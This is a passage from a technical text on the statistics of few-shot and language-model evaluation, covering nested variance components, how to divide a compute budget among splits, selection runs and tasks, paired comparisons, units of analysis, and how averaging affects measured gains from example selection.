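Under the simulation's assumptions, the FLEX design gives an interval of about ±1.1 points for a model with 70% accuracy. Real tasks can vary more than the simulation assumes. When Bragg and colleagues tested UniFew on five text datasets from earlier work, the standard deviation between tasks was 8 to 13 points with one example per class and 3 to 8 points with five. With a standard deviation of 13 points, 90 tasks give an interval of ±2.7 points.

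The best design also depends on the method. With in-context learning, adding a task takes little compute beyond running its queries, so it makes sense to use more tasks with fewer queries each. Methods that search for a prompt or tune settings on every task need more compute to set up each one, which favours fewer tasks with more queries. Researchers can measure both the compute required and σ in a short pilot.

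The simulation also treats the tasks as independent, although *FLEX* allows the same examples to appear in several tasks. The simulation's interval is therefore a closed one. This matters most for the smallest datasets, such as TREC, a collection of questions sorted by answer type, which has only 500 test examples for all 90 tasks.

On such a dataset, adding tasks eventually does little to reduce the total standard error, as a rough calculation shows. If a model always answers 80% of the examples correctly and the other 20% wrong, the choice of 500 examples contributes a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points. This contribution is smaller if the answers to an example change from task to task, but new support examples would add some variation. If the sampling of tasks contributes a standard error of 0.6 points, the total is 1.9 points. Using four times as many tasks would halve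 the 0.6 but reduce the total only to 1.8.

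## Dividing a fixed compute budget among splits, selection runs and tasks

With variance components estimated from a pilot, an evaluator can use the nested variance formula to predict a design's standard error before running it. If the evaluator also knows how much compute each split, run and task takes, they can choose the combination with the lowest predicted standard error that fits the budget.

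### The same 50 runs in two arrangements

In a hypothetical pilot, the standard deviation is 1.0 point for splits, 0.8 for selection runs and 9 for tasks, so the variance components are 1, 0.64 and 81.

| Design (R × S × T) | V_split/R | V_selection/(RS) | V_task/(RST) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10 × 600 | 0.2000 | 0.0128 | 0.0027 | 0.46 |
| 50 × 1 × 600 | 0.0200 | 0.0128 | 0.0027 | 0.19 |
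| 50 × 1 × 60 | 0.0200 | 0.0128 | 0.0270 | 0.24 |

With five splits, the split term makes up 93% of the variance. Giving each of the 50 runs its own split cuts the standard error from 0.46 to 0.19 with the same number of runs and tasks. Dropping nine tenths of the tasks then raises the standard error only to 0.24. The 95% intervals, calculated with t-distribution multipliers, differ even more than the standard errors: about ±1.3 points with five splits (5 × 10 × 600) and ±0.4 with 50 (50 × 1 × 600).

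*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that write software. For a fixed number of runs, the average is most precise when every run uses a new variant of the problem.

The 50 × 1 design cannot separate split variance from selection variance. Every new support set comes with a new split, so the spread between runs reflects only the sum of the two. That sum is enough to compute the standard error, but not to estimate how much the selection seed matters on one fixed pool of labelled examples.

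Repeating selection on a few splits recovers most of this information. With 40 splits, ten of which get a second selection run, the total is still 50 runs and the standard error is 0.20. The ten pairs give a rough estimate of the selection component.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use a similar compromise for coding tests. They want to estimate a model's average success over 880 tasks with five planned runs each, but their budget covers only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If the five runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs whether they agree. The researchers therefore run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 runs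 drawn at random from all 4,400, with a median reduction of 31%.

### Pricing each level

The cost of a level is whatever the evaluator has to pay again for each new unit at that level:

- c_split covers making a split and everything done once per split, such as tuning the method's settings.
- c_selection covers one run of the strategy, including any model it trains to rank the examples.
- c_task covers adapting the method to one task and scoring its queries.

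The unit can be seconds, tokens or money, as long as it is the same throughout. A design costs R × (c_split + S × c_selection + ST × c_task). With a fixed budget C, the number of splits is C divided by the bracket, and substituting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (V_split + V_selection/S + V_task/(ST)) × (c_split + S c_selection + ST c_task)/C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves some constants and three pairs of terms. The pair that contains S alone is S c_selection V_split + c_split V_selection/S. One part grows with S and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. The pair for T works the same way, so the best values are

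S = √(c_split V_selection / (c_selection V_split))

T = √(c_selection V_task / (c_task V_selection))

These two values also minimise the third pair, which depends on the product ST. Neither formula contains the budget, so a larger budget should go entirely into more splits.

Survey statisticians use the two-level version to decide how many households to interview in each district. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, also covers the awkward cases. If the formula gives less than one unit per cluster, the sampler takes one. For a few-shot evaluation, S = 1 means that a split and its selection run always come together, so their costs and variances merge and T has to be recalculated:

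T = √((c_split + c_selection) V_task / (c_task (V_split + V_selection)))

### A cheap classifier and an expensive language model

The invented components above lead to very different designs for two methods with different running times. The first is a small classifier that works on image features computed in advance. Tuning it takes 300 seconds per split, ranking the labelled pool takes 12 seconds per selection run, and training and scoring take 0.03 seconds per task. The second is in-context learning with a large language model. It needs no tuning, so a new split takes 60 seconds. A selection run also takes 60 seconds, and each task takes 40 seconds because it has 80 queries at half a second each.

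| | Small classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| S from the formula | 4 | 0.8, so 1 |
| Best T | 225 | 12 |
| Time for 5 × 10 × 600, standard error 0.46 | 50 minutes | 334 hours |
| Better design | 8 × 4 × 225 | 39 × 1 × 12 |
| Time for the better design | 50 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| Its standard error | 0.40 | 0.46 |

For the language model, 468 tasks spread over 39 splits are as informative as 30,000 tasks on five splits, and take about a fiftieth of the time. The classifier gains less because tuning on each new split takes the most time. Once it has been tuned on a split, it is worth making several selection runs there. The 50 × 1 × 600 design would take the classifier 4.6 hours instead of 50 minutes, even though the number of runs is still 50.

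Methods that train on every task are better evaluated on fewer tasks with more queries in each, as in the *FLEX* design. *Tiny models from tiny data* (2024) uses 120 tasks for its image classifiers.

The optimum is flat, so rough costs are good enough. For the classifier, using two or eight selection runs per split instead of four raises the standard error by 4% at the same budget. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found similar tolerance on 99 programming problems, which they gave to 16 language models five times each. With their variance components, repeating a problem pays once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 model answers, and five repeats are best when it costs about 88. If problems really cost ten times more than that, five repeats are too few, but the interval is only 1.3% wider than the best possible. If they cost ten times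 less, five repeats are too many and the interval is 9% wider. (The paper describes the curve as flat on the side of too many repeats, but these figures show the opposite.)

Zhou and colleagues also calculated that, for the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%, because about 80% of the problems were either always solved or never solved. They recommend running two or three repeats in a pilot to estimate the components, then adding new problems rather than more repeats.

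### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educational researchers have long used generalizability theory to plan measurements this way. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error, which generalizability theory divides into parts with separate causes (NCME, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides*, 2025). A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates the variance components, and a decision study, or D-study, then uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. The pilot and the budget calculation above are a G-study and a D-study for nested data.

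Reliability here usually means the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance of what the evaluator wants to measure divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. A coefficient of 1 means the scores contain no error. Unlike a standard error, the coefficient depends on how much the measured things differ, so the same design can have a high coefficient for ten very different methods and a low one for ten similar methods.

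Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to language models that grade English learners' written requests. The data are simulated with known variances, so they illustrate the method and say nothing about real models. Three models grade 120 responses with four wordings of the instructions, five times each, for 7,200 grades. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree closely, with a median agreement coefficient of 0.93. A researcher who checked only this would conclude that a single grade is very reliable. The D-study gives a lower figure, because another acceptable model or prompt would have ranked the responses differently:

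| Prompts × models × runs | Grades per response | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four grades from two prompts and two models reduce error more than five from one configuration, because the largest source of error is disagreement between models about which responses are better. This disagreement accounts for 9.5% of the total variance, and repeating a run does not reduce it.

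*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in real evaluations of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that include variation from prompts and judge models. For 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. Messing then predicted the standard errors of 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49% but take nine times the compute. Using five prompts and eight repeats would take 120 times the compute of the original design and lower the standard error by only another 5%.

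On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing's procedure therefore used its calls on new questions until all 200 had been asked, then on new prompt wordings. At the same budget, asking each question three times in the same words gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this procedure. At large budgets, the procedure also had roughly half the error of a design that asked each question once, which had run out of questions and left its remaining calls unused.

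In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) tested whether such predictions come true. They compared two ways for a language model to search the web for an answer. The model could search several times for each question and read the results of each search several times. They estimated the components from a pilot with 96 questions, then ran three designs on new questions, using about 34 million tokens for each.

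| Questions × searches × readings | Predicted standard error | Measured standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 446 × 2 × 1 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 298 × 3 × 1 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 174 × 2 × 5 | 1.59 | 1.54 |

The predictions were within 4%, and the design with the most questions was the most precise. A much simpler prediction, which adjusted the pilot's standard error only for the number of questions, did equally well. Separating the components added little here because the designs differed mainly in their number of questions.

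The advantage also depended on whether cost was measured in tokens or money. In money, the comparison between 446 questions and 174 questions with five readings had no clear winner. The provider probably charged less for repeated readings of the same pages because it discounts text the model has already processed.

### When the formula gives the wrong design

The formula leaves out the error floor that overlapping splits create for claims about new data. Suppose the floor is 0.3 points. Moving from 5 × 10 × 600 to 50 × 1 × 600 then reduces the standard error from 0.55 to 0.35, instead of from 0.46 to 0.19. The best S and T stay the same because the floor adds the same variance to every design. A pilot on the same dataset can't detect the floor, so the formula will always appear to justify more splits.

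Interactions add variance terms when the levels are crossed, meaning that the same seeds, prompts or tasks appear on every split. Suppose 0.24 of the selection variance of 0.64 comes from the seed itself, perhaps through the starting parameters it sets, and is the same on every split. If all 50 splits in the 50 × 1 × 600 design use seed 1, averaging over splits does not reduce that 0.24, and the standard error is 0.52 instead of the 0.19 obtained with a new seed on each split.

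Using a single prompt wording has the same effect as using a single seed. Messing ran simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because adding comparisons narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

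The rule that each run should use a new split also depends on noise shrinking in proportion to the number of repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) studies a measure in which part of the noise shrinks with the square of that number. In that case, some repetition is worthwhile even if a new item takes no more compute than a repeat.

Errors in the estimated variance components are harder to avoid. In Kishore's example, the variance between models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval is this wide because the estimate uses only three models. When Ning and colleagues raised the number of searches per question from two to five on the same 48 questions, the share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%, and the share due to searches rose from 16.5% to 55.0%. One faulty condition can also dominate the estimate. Messing excluded a prompt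 that did not ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance on MMLU from 2.7% to 70%.

Components from one dataset may not suit another. Die and colleagues found it best to repeat the step that copies RNA into DNA when studying blueberry leaves, but to extract more RNA when studying stems and fruit.

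An error in estimating the split component affects the design most. With the invented components, a pilot of five splits, four selection runs per split and 100 tasks per run would estimate this component as zero or less about one time in ten. For the small classifier with a budget of 50 minutes, the formulas give the following designs, depending on the pilot's estimate. The true standard deviation is 1.0 in every case.

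| Split deviation in the pilot | Recommended design | Predicted standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 144 × 225 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 5 × 16 × 225 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 8 × 4 × 225 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 9 × 2 × 225 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

(The last design goes about 1% over the budget.)

Overestimating the split component by a factor of two hardly affects precision, but if the estimate is zero, the formula assigns all 144 selection runs to one split and the error bar is twelve times too small. It therefore makes sense to enter a value from the upper part of the plausible range and to use at least five splits, even if the formula gives fewer.

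The evaluator should use the pilot only to choose the design. After the full evaluation, the standard deviation of the R split averages, divided by √R, gives a standard error that doesn't depend on the pilot's components. This can't be calculated from a single split, so the mistaken 0.08 would go unnoticed. If a new split takes little compute, as for the language model, the evaluator can avoid most of the difficulty by using a new split for every selection run. The design then depends only on the sum of the split and selection components.

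## Comparing two methods on the same splits and tasks

To decide whether method A is better than method B, an evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between their average scores, not of each average. A paired comparison can make that standard error much smaller. The evaluator scores both methods on the same splits, seeds and tasks, then analyses the difference on each.

### Why pairing helps

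Some tasks are hard for almost every method, and a difference between two scores on the same task largely cancels that shared difficulty. Let a and b be the amounts by which the two methods' scores on a task differ from their own averages. The difference between the scores then deviates from its average by a − b, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over all tasks gives

Var(A − B) = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)

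The covariance is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. It is zero if each method runs on its own independently drawn tasks, and positive if both tend to do badly on the same tasks. If both methods' scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the covariance is ρσ² and the variance of the difference between the scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.675 between two combinations of image model and adaptation method on Traffic Signs. With that correlation, a σ of 10 points and 600 independent tasks, the results are:

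| Tasks | Standard deviation of one difference | Standard error of the average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each method | 14.1 | 0.58 | ±1.13 |
| Shared | 8.1 | 0.33 | ±0.65 |

A 1-point lead is clear when both methods are tested on the same tasks but inconclusive when each is tested on separate tasks. Matching the precision of shared tasks would take 1/(1 − ρ) = 3.1 times as many separate tasks, or about 1,850 per method.

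*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) derives the same factor and applies it to an economic simulator that learns tax policies with and without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions was between 0.68 and 0.99, depending on the policy goal and the outcome measured. In one setting, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was −0.052 to −0.027. The unpaired interval for the same average change was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

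Sharma notes that pairing doesn't reduce precision when the correlation is zero, but does when it is negative. With few runs, pairing slightly widens the confidence interval even at zero correlation. Five pairs need a t-distribution multiplier of 2.78, whereas two independent groups of five need 2.31, so pairing narrows the interval only when the correlation exceeds about 0.3.

### What the two methods should share

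Bouthillier and colleagues recommend drawing new seeds for every run and giving both methods the same seeds within a run. In a few-shot evaluation, both methods should get the same data split, including the labelled pool and the validation examples, and the same classes and queries in each task. If the methods differ only in their classifier, language model or prompt wording, they should also get the same support examples in the same order.

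Two selection strategies can't share a support set, because the evaluator is comparing their choices of support set. But they can choose from the same labelled pool and be tested on the same classes and queries, with the same model and prompt. Sharing a selection seed helps only if the seed affects both strategies similarly, for example when both start from the same random example. The same applies to initialisation seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues expect sharing one between different neural network architectures to bring little benefit but do no harm.

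The earlier invented variance components (1 for the split, 4 for selection and 100 for tasks) show how much this limits the gain. Suppose that sharing a split or a support set gives the two methods' corresponding effects a correlation of 0.8, and that sharing tasks gives a correlation of 0.675. For a design with 5 splits, 10 selection runs and 600 tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

| What the methods share | Standard error of the difference |
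|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Splits and tasks | 0.49 |
| Splits, tasks and support sets | 0.34 |

With shared splits and tasks only, the selection runs contribute two thirds of the remaining variance.

A paired comparison still needs several splits, because A's advantage over B can itself vary from split to split.

The evaluator should save the list of examples in every task, because sharing a seed does not guarantee identical tasks. The scores for each task are also worth publishing. Lafargue and colleagues point out that other researchers need them to make a paired comparison with a new method, because averages and error bars are not enough.

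### Paired tests on nine image datasets

Lafargue and colleagues compared six combinations of model and method on nine datasets, which gave 15 pairs per dataset and 135 comparisons in total. Checking whether the two open confidence intervals, which allow for new data, overlapped gave 57 conclusive comparisons. Paired tests on the same kind of tasks raised the number to 94, and tuning the number of queries per task raised it to 97.

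Only part of the increase from 57 to 94 comes from pairing, because the overlap check is stricter than necessary. In the example with 600 tasks, each method's own interval is ±0.80 points, so the intervals separate only when the gap between the methods exceeds 1.60 points. An ordinary unpaired test requires a gap of 1.13 points, and a paired test requires 0.65. The overlap check therefore misses differences between 1.13 and 1.60 points that an unpaired test would detect.

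The paired tests matter most for methods that use the same image model, since their scores are close. Lafargue and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning the whole model for each task is worth the computing time by comparing it with two faster methods in 36 cases. Only one case was conclusive without pairing, while paired tests found fine-tuning significantly worse in 14 cases and significantly better in four. They conclude that fine-tuning offers little advantage, although its results depend on the chosen hyperparameters.

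On the Fungi dataset with CLIP features, logistic regression scored 74.78 ± 1.89 and fine-tuning scored 71.87 ± 1.96, so the intervals overlap. In a paired comparison with smaller tasks, logistic regression scored 3.2 ± 0.8 points higher.

Under the customary method, with closed intervals, 114 of the 135 comparisons were conclusive. Of these, 27 became inconclusive with open intervals and conclusive again with pairing. Lafargue and colleagues report that paired tests failed to confirm 12 of the 114 and reversed one. But if only 94 comparisons were conclusive with pairing, at least 20 of the 114 must have gone unconfirmed, not 12, unless the counts cover different sets of comparisons.

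The reversal was on Traffic Signs. Fine-tuned DINO, another image model, beat a nearest-average classifier on CLIP features under the customary method but lost to it in the paired test. Pairing alone can't reverse the ranking, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. The two results used different tasks, and sampling without replacement probably gave the larger classes more weight.

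Paired intervals can be misleading when both methods are nearly perfect. On the bird dataset, with ten examples per class, fine-tuning and logistic regression on DINOv2 features differed by 0.000 ± 0.000 points, which means they tied on every task. But the dataset has enough images for only about 20 such tasks, and 20 ties are still compatible with the methods differing on as many as one task in seven.

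### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which adds a kind of chance that pairing does not remove. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variance in a model's score:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Scores vary with the choice of questions, since some are harder than others (data variance), and with randomness in a model's answers to a fixed question (prediction variance). A paired comparison uses the same questions for both models, so the data variance they share cancels. The prediction variance remains because the models' answers are separate random draws, but averaging several answers per question reduces it.

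Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4% | 8% |
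| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

The pattern follows from a simple model that Wang fits to the data. At 50% accuracy, half of the variance of a single answer comes from the difficulty of the question and half from randomness in the answer. Pairing removes most of the variance from question difficulty, and averaging removes most of the variance from randomness, so either step alone reduces the standard error by only about 30%. After both steps, the remaining variance comes mainly from differences in which questions are hard for each model.

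Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. In a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem. Averaging over five consecutive snapshots of each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. For comparisons with one answer per question, Wang suggests using a single model's standard error as a rough estimate of the standard error of the paired difference. If the two models have equal variances, this assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their scores.

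Wang criticises the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone, because the benchmark has fewer than 100 problems and a different set could change the scores considerably.

When selection strategies are compared, the choice of support set behaves like prediction noise, because each strategy chooses its own. If the language model always produces its most likely answer, there is no other prediction noise to reduce.

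Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure for some uses. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another is right 90% of the time. Their average accuracies differ by 30 points, but a user who asks each question many times and takes the most common answer would get nearly every question right with either model. Wang also notes that with enough answers, even a tiny but consistent difference becomes statistically significant, so the evaluator needs a separate standard for how large a difference matters.

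### How often one method beats the other

Bouthillier and colleagues propose such a standard based on the probability that A outperforms B in a single run. The evaluator runs both methods on the same series of splits and seeds and calculates the share of runs that A wins. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator draws the same number of paired results with replacement, recalculates the share, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the shares. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter.

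In simulations based on the variance in their five case studies, they compared this rule with two common practices. Under both, A counts as better if its lead exceeds a fixed threshold of about two standard deviations of a single run, chosen to match the typical size of published improvements.

| Criterion | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method, fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
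| Average of 50 runs, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The 30% applies even when the evaluator tunes the hyperparameters once and reuses them. With full re-tuning for every run, the rule came close to the best possible result.

Averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than using a single run because the threshold stays fixed at 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Suppose A wins 75% of independent, normally distributed runs, which makes its true lead 0.95σ. The difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of σ√(2/50) = 0.2σ, so the measured lead will nearly always be between 0.5σ and 1.4σ and will almost never reach the threshold. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, so it exceeds the threshold by chance about 23% of the time.

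Letting the threshold shrink with the standard error fixes this. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the average lead over 50 runs needs to exceed only 1.645 × 0.2σ = 0.33σ. An improvement of 0.95σ would then be missed about once in a thousand evaluations. Bouthillier and colleagues make the same point about the t-test, which differs from their simulated comparison of averages only in how it sets the threshold.

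A weakness of the rule requiring a 0.75 probability of outperforming is that this probability depends on the evaluation design as well as the methods. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, a method with a true lead of 1 point wins 62% of independent comparisons. If shared splits and support sets reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1 point, it wins 84%. The same lead therefore meets the 0.75 standard only in the second design. Anyone who reports this probability should also say what the runs shared and how many tasks each contained.

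The condition on the upper end of the interval also has no effect in most evaluations. With fewer than about 58 pairs, the interval is so wide that whenever its lower end is above 0.5, its upper end is above 0.75. For example, a method that won 20 of 29 runs (69%) would pass.

Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that 29 runs per method are enough to detect a true probability of 0.75 that A beats B, with a 5% miss rate. Their formula is for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within 29 matched pairs raises the miss rate to about 17%, and reducing it to 5% takes roughly 45 pairs. A t-test on the paired differences uses their sizes as well as their signs, so it generally needs fewer runs when the differences are close to normally distributed.

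### Which results count as independent

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. To calculate it, the evaluator has to decide how many independent differences there are. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls counting related observations as independent "pseudoreplication". To avoid this, it recommends finding the level at which the experimental conditions are drawn afresh and treating each draw as one observation, called the unit of analysis.

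The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Tasks can be the unit for a claim about a fixed dataset and fixed support sets. For a claim about a method's average over splits, the evaluator should average the runs and tasks on each split and analyse one difference per split. If one method leads by 0.9, 0.4, 1.3, 0.2 and 0.7 points on five splits, its average lead is 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.19, and the 95% interval is 0.7 ± 0.5. For claims about new data of the same kind, the standard error also has to account for examples shared between splits.

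Evidence about how two methods compare on new datasets has to come from several datasets. Eve and colleagues limit their analysis to single datasets because comparisons across datasets need different statistical methods. In an invented evaluation, strategy A leads strategy B by 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 points on four datasets and trails by 0.2 and 0.4 on two others, an average lead of 0.4. Each dataset has 50 runs of 600 tasks. The difference between the strategies has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and 8 points between tasks within a run.

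| Unit of analysis | Number of differences | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 180,000 | 0.02 | below 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Run | 300 | 0.12 | 0.0009 |
| Dataset | 6 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The average lead is the same in every row. The tiny p-values don't apply to a seventh dataset, because more tasks and runs make the measured lead on each of the six more precise without showing how much the lead varies elsewhere. Even for a claim about these six datasets, 300 is too large a sample size if the 50 runs on each dataset share five splits.

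The variance of an average of k runs with correlation ρ is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance for independent runs. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this factor to a study with eight tasks and 50 seeds per task. Results from the same task had a correlation of 0.675, which matches the figure for Traffic Signs only by coincidence. The factor is 1 + 49 × 0.675 = 34.1, so the 400 results contained about as much information as 400/34.1 = 11.7 independent ones. Unlimited seeds on the same eight tasks would have raised this only to 8/0.675 = 11.9.

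Averaging repeated runs within each unit avoids counting them as independent, without discarding data. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) runs each version of a software agent three times per problem. It averages the three runs, takes the difference between two versions on each problem, and computes the standard error of the mean difference using the number of problems (93 or 100) as the sample size. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks 30 questions in six wordings each and counts 30 independent units, not 180.

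Another solution is to keep one result per unit. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 25 separately pretrained language models, each fine-tuned with five seeds, but analyses only one seed per model. This gives 25 independent runs instead of 125 related ones.

### What a Wilcoxon test can support

Researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two methods across datasets. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. In the example with six datasets, the losses of 0.2 and 0.4 points have ranks 1 and 3, which add up to 4. If every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 7 of the 64 possible patterns of signs would give a total of 4 or less. Including equally extreme results in the other direction doubles this to 14,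 so the p-value is 14/64, or about 0.22.

The test uses ranks, so one dataset with an enormous gain can't determine the result by itself. But it has little power with few datasets. With five, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if A wins on all of them. With six, A has to win on every one to reach significance. A method that improves results on 85% of all datasets would win on all six only 38% of the time.

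Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers typically use only three to five datasets. They describe an alternative by Dror and colleagues, which tests each dataset separately, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts a method only if it improves results on all of them. This works better with few datasets, but it supports a claim only about those datasets.

A significant Wilcoxon result across datasets supports the claim that gains tend to be positive on datasets like the ones tested. It doesn't show that the gain is large or that it occurs on every dataset. The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, which related collections may not be. Of the six text datasets that Pecher and colleagues used, four contain user requests sorted by intent and two contain news. They report a 0.16-point gain as significant by this test. If they ran a two-sided test on one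 difference per dataset, significance would require a gain on all six. Ranking differences from 50 runs on one dataset instead can give a far smaller p-value, but the result applies only to that dataset.

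## How averaging hides or inflates a gain from example selection

Averaging over repeated runs can't hide the mean gain from a selection strategy, although Pecher and colleagues warn that repeating everything 50 times "may also obscure the benefit of selection strategies". Suppose a strategy beats random selection by 2 points on average, and the difference varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected difference is 2 points for both a single run and the average of 50, but the standard error falls from 4 points to 0.6, so repetition makes the gain easier to see.

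An average doesn't show how a gain is distributed. A 2-point gain may occur everywhere, or it may come from a few datasets, from avoiding a few very bad support sets, or only from prompts with very few examples. Averaging three runs loses this information just as averaging 50 does, but an evaluator who keeps all 50 scores can recover much more of it than one who has only three. The remedy is therefore to report more than the mean rather than to do fewer runs.

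### The gains in the selection study

Pecher and colleagues tested 23 strategies on six text datasets and eight image datasets. They found an average gain over classic selection of 1.5 points for in-context learning and 0.5 points for gradient-based methods (meta-learning and fine-tuning).

These figures seem to describe the best strategies. Nineteen of the 23 strategies rank examples on a single property, and their average gain on the text datasets works out to only 0.3 points for in-context learning and −0.4 points for gradient-based methods. The best of these 19 for in-context learning, which picks examples that are hard for a model to learn, gained 1.3 to 1.8 points depending on the language model, or 1.5 on average. ACSESS, which combines several strategies, gained 2.1 to 2.7 points with the language models and 0.5 to 1.8 points with the gradient-based methods.

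The best of 19 strategies will look good even if none of them works, so the gains need a yardstick for noise.

### Random selection as a check on leftover noise

The reused random set can be used to measure noise, because its expected score equals that of classic selection. The measured differences between the two, −0.04 to +0.46 points for the five language models, are therefore noise, typically 0.3 points in size. With that much noise, the best of 19 useless strategies would appear to gain about 0.5 points on one model. The strategy that picks hard examples gained more than twice that on all five, so its gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

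The small numbers beside each gain in the paper's tables are standard deviations across datasets, not across runs. For the reused random set, this spread is also noise, so a single dataset's in-context result is uncertain by about 1 point even after 50 runs. Pecher and colleagues report a deviation of 0.1 points for splits and tasks, but they calculated it from heavily averaged scores, so it does not capture this uncertainty.

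A 1-point error is surprisingly large for an average over 50 independent support sets, because results from single sets would need a standard deviation of about 7 points to produce it. If only five or ten of the sets were effectively independent, a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points would produce the same error.

The same measure helps in judging whether a gain differs between datasets. For ACSESS with language models, the spread across text datasets was 0.5 to 1.3 points, about the same as for random selection, so there is no clear sign that its true gain varied. On image datasets, the spread was 0.4 to 1.0 points for ACSESS and only 0.1 to 0.3 for random selection, so the true gain probably did vary there.

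### Gains on only some datasets

Pecher and colleagues found that selection gained about 2 points on image datasets with many noisy examples or very unequal class sizes, and about 0.1 points on clean, balanced ones. These figures must refer to the better strategies, because the 19 single-property strategies had a negative average gain on images. A benchmark of eight datasets would then show an average gain of 0.6 points if two of them were noisy, and 1.5 points if six were. Someone with noisy data should expect about 2 points in either case.

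A few datasets can also account for most of a large average. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, choose one fixed set of 128 examples for the prompt. They look for a set that would push a small model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the full training data would. These are the gains over the average of five random sets:

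| Dataset | Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | +14.5 | +19.1 |
| GeoQuery (database queries) | +11.3 | +5.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | +4.7 | +1.1 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | +4.6 | +2.3 |
| SMCalFlow (calendar requests) | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| MTOP (assistant requests) | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Break (breaking up questions) | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| NL2Bash (shell commands) | −0.1 | +11.9 |
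| CMSQA (common sense) | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean | +4.8 | +4.9 |
| Median | +3.7 | +1.9 |

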